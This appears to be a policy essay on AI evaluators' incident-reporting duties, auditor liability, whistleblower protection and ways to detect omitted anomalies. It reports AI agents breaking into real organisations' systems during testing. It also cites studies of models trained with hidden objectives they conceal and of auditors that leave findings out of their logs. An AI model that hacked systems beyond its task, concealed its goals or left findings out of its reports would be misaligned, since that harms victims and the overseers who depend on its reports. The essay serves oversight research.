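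The injury requirement would matter if the data in the traffic turned out to be the model's own weights. Theft of the weights could put a dangerous model in the hands of criminals, but under the three state laws it isn't a critical safety incident unless somebody is hurt or it meets one of the other definitions. Under the federal bill, the theft alone would be enough. Under all four, somebody first has to find out what the data was, which depends on whether anyone kept the network logs.

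The state laws are hardest to defend in the case of the break-in. Most people would expect a developer to tell the government that its model had broken into a stranger's computer. The state laws would probably apply if the computer belonged to a hospital and the break-in injured a patient, because the developer would arguably have lost control of the model. They don't apply if the same behaviour happens to injure no one. The federal bill is less clear than it looks, because it doesn't define loss of control. A developer could argue that it had control throughout, because the model was following instructions to attack what everyone thought was a simulation and staff could have stopped it at any time.

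It is also unclear how the European rules apply to a model that isn't yet on the market there, and a break-in that exposes only a few hundred rows of data may not count as a serious breach.

None of the US incident rules requires the developer to tell the database's owner, although separate data-breach laws might. In all three cases, the first report the auditor must make is the one its contract requires. Without that requirement, an auditor outside the federal bill's licensing scheme could stay silent about all three and not break these incident-reporting rules.

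### What company filings leave out

Securities disclosures suggest how much a high reporting threshold can exclude. Companies listed on US stock markets have to tell investors about material matters. A 2026 study matched 307 AI incidents to companies' securities filings and found that the filings specifically identified only four of them, or 1.3%.

This doesn't show that the companies broke the law. An incident can badly hurt one person yet be too small to affect a very large company's finances, and a company may describe a risk in general terms without naming the event behind it.

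We also can't infer from the study how often AI auditors stay silent. The filings came from companies deciding what investors needed to know, whereas an auditor decides what to tell a developer, usually in private. The 307 cases were also incidents that somebody had already identified, while an anomaly that an auditor dismisses may never appear in any database. A comparable study of auditors would need their complete logs to compare what the auditors saw with what they reported. The 1.3% is better evidence that a reporting threshold set for one purpose, such as protecting investors, will leave out most of what matters for another.

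From January 1, 2027, California law requires the state to publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could be nearly empty even though models from several companies broke into real organisations' systems in 2026.

### The reporting duties side by side

| Law or agreement | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does the auditor have its own duty? |
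|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, though members of the public may report |
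| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | Nearly the same definition as California's | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027; audits from 2028 | Frontier developer | The same four kinds of incident | 72 hours after a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only to produce the annual compliance report, which need not list anomalies |
| White House accord | Nobody has a legal duty | None | None | No |
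| FRONTIER Act bill, not yet law | Frontier developer; licensed verifier | For developers, similar incidents but with no injury requirement for loss of control or access to weights; for verifiers, their own findings | Developer: 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; verifier: every six months, plus seven days or 72 hours for urgent findings | Yes, if it is a licensed verifier |

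## Making the duty hold: liability, protection and detection of silence

An auditor that breaks its contract by leaving the folder listing out of its log will probably face no consequences. The developer doesn't know the listing exists, and under the current statutes nobody else has a right to hear about it. Lawsuits, whistleblower laws and payment rules can make silence less attractive, but a lawsuit or a penalty is possible only if somebody finds out what the auditor saw.

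### What the developer can claim

Under American law, an accountant owes its client a contractual duty to work with proper care and a separate duty not to commit fraud, according to Casebriefs' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche, Niven & Co*. An AI auditor would presumably owe a developer similar duties. If the contract doesn't mention anomalies, the two sides would have to argue about what a careful evaluator reports, and the field has no common standard to settle that. A logging clause like the sample one lets the developer point to the missing entry instead.

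Proving a loss is harder. Suppose the folder listing was an early sign of a fault that later cost the developer $5 million. Civil courts generally require the developer to show that the auditor's silence more likely than not caused the loss, so the claim would fail if a review of the listing had only a one-in-ten chance of finding the fault. Professional contracts also commonly cap damages, often at the amount of the fee.

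The auditor in the earlier example thinks there is a 3% chance that an anomaly comes from a real fault. Reporting it costs the auditor $3,500 and brings an expected reputational benefit of $1,500, for a net cost of $2,000. Suppose that, if the fault is real, there is a 10% chance that the omission is discovered and the developer wins the capped maximum of $300,000. The expected cost of silence is then 0.03 × 0.10 × $300,000, or $900, so the auditor still does better by saying nothing.

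The contract could instead let the developer withhold part of the fee until someone has checked the log, and keep that money if entries are missing. The developer then doesn't need to prove that a particular omission caused a loss. The amount has to be modest, because common-law courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum that looks like a punishment.

### Investors, lenders and victims

People outside the contract have a much weaker claim. The classic case concerned Fred Stern and Company, a rubber importer. In 1924 its auditors certified accounts in which managers had overstated what customers owed. The auditors knew that Stern would use the accounts to raise money, and supplied 32 numbered copies. A company called Ultramares lent Stern money after seeing one, and Stern went bankrupt in 1925.

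In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) ruled for New York's highest court that carelessness alone didn't make the auditors liable to a lender they had no contract with. He feared that one slip could otherwise expose an auditor to claims of any size from anyone. The auditors could still be liable for fraud, which could include certifying accounts they didn't genuinely believe were accurate.

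California's Supreme Court took a slightly wider view in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Investors had bought into Osborne, a computer maker, after its auditor approved accounts showing a small profit. Their expert witness said Osborne had lost more than $3 million, and that the auditor had found serious weaknesses in the company's controls but had not reported them to management. The court still held that the auditor owed a general duty of care only to its client, but it allowed outsiders to sue over a careless false statement if they belonged to a limited group the auditor had meant to inform.

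The court took that exception from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American case law. An outsider relying on section 552 has to show several things:

- The auditor supplied false information and didn't take reasonable care over it.
- The auditor meant the information for a limited group that included the outsider, or knew that the client would pass it on to that group.
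- The outsider justifiably relied on it in the kind of transaction the auditor had in mind, and lost money as a result.

Suppose a developer tells its auditor that it will show the report to eight banks considering a loan. The banks could meet the second condition, but someone who found the report online and bought shares could not. If the report simply omits the folder listing, the banks will struggle to meet the first condition, because leaving out one oddity rarely makes a report false. If the report said "We saw no behaviour that we could not explain", that statement would be false, and the banks could sue over it if they could also prove that it caused their loss.

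Section 552 also allows someone with a public duty to supply information to be held liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. If Congress or a state required auditors to report anomalies, an auditor might therefore face many more claimants than if it had only promised to report them. Lawmakers who didn't want this would have to say so, as Congress did when it shielded financial auditors from private suits over their reports to the SEC.

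Unlike the banks, the owner of a hacked database never read the audit. Another part of the Restatement, section 324A, can make a company liable to strangers if it carelessly performs a safety service for someone else. It applies only to physical harm, so an injured hospital patient would have a better case than a business that lost data. The patient would also have to show that the auditor's carelessness increased the danger, or meet one of the section's alternative tests.

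An evaluator that runs the test machines itself, as Irregular did, faces an additional liability risk, because a victim could argue that it ran them carelessly, regardless of what it reported afterwards.

### How liability changes what auditors write

Fear of being sued can lead auditors to report every oddity, but it can also make their reports vaguer. An auditor who writes "We read 2,000 transcripts and found no unexplained file access" can be sued if that is untrue. A lawyer reviewing the draft will prefer "Our procedures may not have identified all relevant behaviour", which is much safer because it is always true, but gives the developer no information.

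Auditors can also protect themselves by stating that the report is for the developer alone. This defeats most claims under section 552 but gives auditors a reason to oppose publication.

A contract can reduce this pressure by separating facts from judgements. The auditor would be liable if it knowingly left an anomaly out of the log, or misstated how much it had examined. It would not be liable if it marked the folder listing "probably harmless" in good faith and was wrong. Hiding an anomaly would then be much riskier for the auditor than reporting it.

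### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

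According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents into other people's systems, and that its testing is a public nuisance. The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies, the penalties would total up to about $400,000. The court could count violations very differently, but the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more to OpenAI.

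The suit's defendants are two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed parties, which are placeholders that let the state add others later. Nothing public suggests that the state intends to add evaluators. The suit also doesn't rest on a duty to report anomalies. But if courts accept that careless testing is a public nuisance, a state could try the same argument against an outside company that runs such tests.

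The suit may also affect what developers write down. The complaint takes its count of more than 80 incidents from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office. Other developers may conclude that a long list of incidents will end up in a lawsuit. A state can reasonably use a company's admissions of serious incidents against it, but for minor anomalies, the drug-trial rule that a report isn't an admission would probably work better.

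### When a confidentiality clause gives way

An auditor that wants to report to anyone other than the developer will usually need an exception to its confidentiality clause. American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term if the public interest clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it, for example if the term would conceal a crime. But an auditor can't predict how a court would weigh those interests, so the possibility of such a ruling is a poor basis for deciding whether to report.

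Some statutes are clearer. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

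These exceptions apply to suspected lawbreaking, and an unexplained anomaly rarely gives anyone reason to suspect that. They might cover an auditor who has seen a model break into a stranger's database, but almost certainly not one who has seen an agent list the files in a folder.

### Who has protection from retaliation

California's SB 53 protects a developer's own safety staff, defined as "covered employees" who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish these employees for reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

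Under the statute, as published on FindLaw, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the company's conduct might deter other covered employees.

None of this covers contracted auditors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that evaluation providers get no protection for making reports or for helping a government investigation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but lawmakers removed that protection along with a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They made these changes to address opposition to the bill.

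The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliating even against an employee, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. LawAI thinks the fine won't deter a large developer, though a lawsuit by the employee might.

An evaluator's staff have some protection from their own employer. California's general whistleblower law applies to employees in every industry who report suspected violations of the law to the government. A METR employee who reported a developer's violation could probably sue METR if it fired them for doing so. But the law wouldn't stop the developer from ending METR's access, which is the more likely form of retaliation.

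The European Union's protection is much wider. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers the companies that those people own or work for. Member states must prohibit retaliation, including cancelling a contract for services, causing a loss of business and blacklisting. If a whistleblower proves that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation unless the other side justifies its actions.

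The Directive also overrides confidentiality agreements. A person who reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach isn't liable for making it, and no contract can waive this protection. Before going public, a whistleblower normally has to report to the authorities and wait up to three months, or six in some cases, for appropriate action. Imminent danger to the public is one of the exceptions.

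The AI Act applies these rules to reports of infringements of the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* shows. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the protection didn't automatically cover such reports until August 2, 2026. The whistleblower tool is an anonymous inbox at the AI Office, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) includes contractors among its intended users.

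| Who makes the report | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety employee | Protected | Protected |
| Evaluator's employee | Protected from their own employer if they report a suspected violation; not from the developer | Protected from both |
| Freelance tester | Not protected, unless a court treats the tester as an employee | Protected |
| Evaluator as a company | Not protected | Protected if one of its staff makes the report |

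The European rules still depend on a breach of the law, though a reasonable suspicion that one has happened or is very likely to happen is enough. That might cover an auditor who sees signs that a developer is hiding serious incidents from the AI Office, but it wouldn't cover the folder listing. The Directive also works through national law, so an evaluator in California testing a Californian company's model may find it hard to use.

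Under the Directive, member states may let an authority close a case because the breach is "clearly minor", but the person who reported it keeps their protection. A contract could do the same for anomalies by letting the developer decide that an entry needs no action while barring the developer from penalising the auditor who made it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on the developer's staff, who may have more to lose by talking. In October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, made their cases public. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

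Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

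Both men say that OpenAI gave their contact with evaluators as the reason for firing them. Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and Balesni called the stated reason a pretext.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). OpenAI has published no evidence for this and says it generally keeps employment matters private. An outsider can't tell which account is right.

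The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't, and METR was one of the four organisations in the November agreements.

The dispute could still make employees more cautious, whoever is right. The engineer who remembers an odd folder listing now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, and that two of them say OpenAI mentioned their conversations with outsiders. SB 53 wouldn't clearly help her, because it protects reports to the government, to a person with authority over her and to certain colleagues, but doesn't list outside evaluators. The developer could give her a written rule that staff may describe any model behaviour to the embedded evaluators without facing discipline. It could then restrict what the evaluators publish, and employees would still know what they may say.

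### What happened when pollution auditors stopped depending on their clients

Protection from retaliation doesn't help much if an auditor prefers to keep its client happy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

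Certain factories in Gujarat had to commission a yearly pollution audit from an outside firm, which they picked and paid themselves. The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 of these factories. They randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement and left the others as they were. Under the new arrangement:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
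3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the sites and repeated about 20% of the measurements, which the researchers call back-checks.
4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both arrangements, so the new one attracting more honest firms can't fully explain it. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

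This is good evidence that auditors' honesty depends on their incentives. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the main result doesn't show how much each one contributed. The auditors were also reporting false numbers, which is worse than leaving out an anomaly. And factory chimney emissions have a legal limit, which most AI behaviour lacks.

### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

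Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, works under something close to Gujarat's old arrangement, because Anthropic chose it and is paying it directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The deal is not exclusive. Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

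Accenture may well report everything it sees, but a consultant who finds forty harmless-looking anomalies has little reason to annoy the client by reporting them.

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on training, and the fund could pay evaluators a fixed fee. That wouldn't end every argument about independence. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, yet critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

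Random assignment is much harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could do much the same job, but there are only a few dozen AI evaluators, and they specialise. If three organisations can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and one is busy and another has a conflict of interest, only one is left. A developer also has to trust an embedded evaluator with its secrets, so it will want some say in who is chosen. A workable compromise might let the developer approve a list of qualified evaluators in advance, from which the fund would choose. The developer could reject an evaluator only for a stated reason, such as a security problem, and couldn't drop one because of its last report.

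Back-checks suit a small market best, because the checker doesn't need to repeat the whole evaluation. Suppose the checker rereads a random 20% of the transcripts, as in Gujarat. If an odd behaviour appears in one transcript, the checker has a 20% chance of reading that transcript. If it appears in five, the chance of reading at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The checker is therefore likely to come across a repeated oddity that the auditor left out, but may not recognise it.

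The checks change incentives even though they cover only a fifth of the work, because the auditor doesn't know which fifth. In the earlier example, staying silent saved the auditor $2,000. If the developer withholds a sum F for each missing entry, and the chance of discovery is d, the auditor does better by reporting when

d × F > $2,000

The penalty F has to exceed $20,000 if the chance of discovery is 10%, but $4,000 is enough if the chance is 50%. Better detection lets a contract use smaller penalties, which are easier to enforce and less likely to frighten auditors into reporting everything as urgent.

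### Finding out what an auditor left out

Any check requires transcripts that the auditor can't edit or delete. The developer could hold them, but a developer that wants a short log has no reason to look for missing entries. An independent custodian, such as the payment fund, could keep a copy or at least the secure fingerprint of each file. The custodian would need strong security. For the most sensitive tests, it might have to leave the transcripts on the developer's premises and send the checker there.

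Better tools may find omissions later. Anthropic's first transcript search missed an incident that staff found within weeks, and next year's models will probably be better at reading transcripts than this year's. Anyone who rescans old transcripts should judge the auditor by the threshold it recorded at the time, because a folder listing may look alarming once everyone knows what the model did later.

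A second auditor makes it possible to estimate how many anomalies nobody has found. Suppose auditor A logs 20 anomalies and auditor B, working separately on the same transcripts, logs 15, and 10 appear in both logs. B found half of A's anomalies, so B probably finds about half of all of them. The estimated total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two auditors logged 25 different anomalies, which leaves about five that neither reported. Biologists use this method of estimation to count fish. It assumes that the auditors work independently and that every anomaly is equally easy to find. If both rely on the same AI model to read transcripts, they will miss the same anomalies, and the true total will be higher than 30.

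A more direct method is to plant faults. The custodian inserts, say, 20 known faults among the real transcripts and counts how many the auditor logs. If the auditor logs 12, its estimated detection rate is 60%. If it also logged 30 real anomalies, there were probably about 50 in total. With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real anomalies between about 37 and 83. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, and the custodian has to remove them before anyone relies on the results.

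Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives an early measure of how much an automated auditor misses. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden flaw, then gave it to AI agents to audit. A single agent found the root cause in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

Human auditors did better in a related exercise described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). Three of four teams found the hidden objective. The fourth team did not find it and, like most contracted auditors, had only API access.

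A newer test set, *AuditBench* (2026), contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. *AuditBench* found that tools that worked well on their own often didn't help an AI agent investigate. Stronger models have appeared since all three studies, so the 13% and 42% probably don't reflect what AI auditors can do now. All three studies also used hidden tendencies that researchers had trained into a model, which differ from a stray event in one transcript.

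These experiments measure failure to notice anomalies. An AI agent in a research exercise has no client to please, so its 87% failure rate presumably has nothing to do with withholding findings. In a real audit, a missing entry could mean that the auditor never saw the anomaly or that it saw it and kept quiet. Training, time and better access can help with the first problem, while the penalties and payment rules described above are aimed at the second. An auditor that loses money for every planted fault it overlooks will also avoid difficult engagements.

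One way to distinguish them is to give the auditor a practice test with no real client. Suppose it logs 60 of 100 planted faults in the practice test but only 35 of 100 similar ones during a real engagement. A gap that wide would almost never arise by chance. The auditor may be holding back with the client, or it may have tried harder on the practice test when it knew it was being measured.

The auditor's working records give better evidence. If a planted fault appears in a tester's private notes but not in the log, the tester noticed it and somebody left it out. Auditors who know that others will read their notes may write fewer of them, so the software they use to read transcripts could save a dated record of each passage a tester flags and send a copy to the custodian. The tester could then mark the passage "probably harmless" but couldn't delete the flag.
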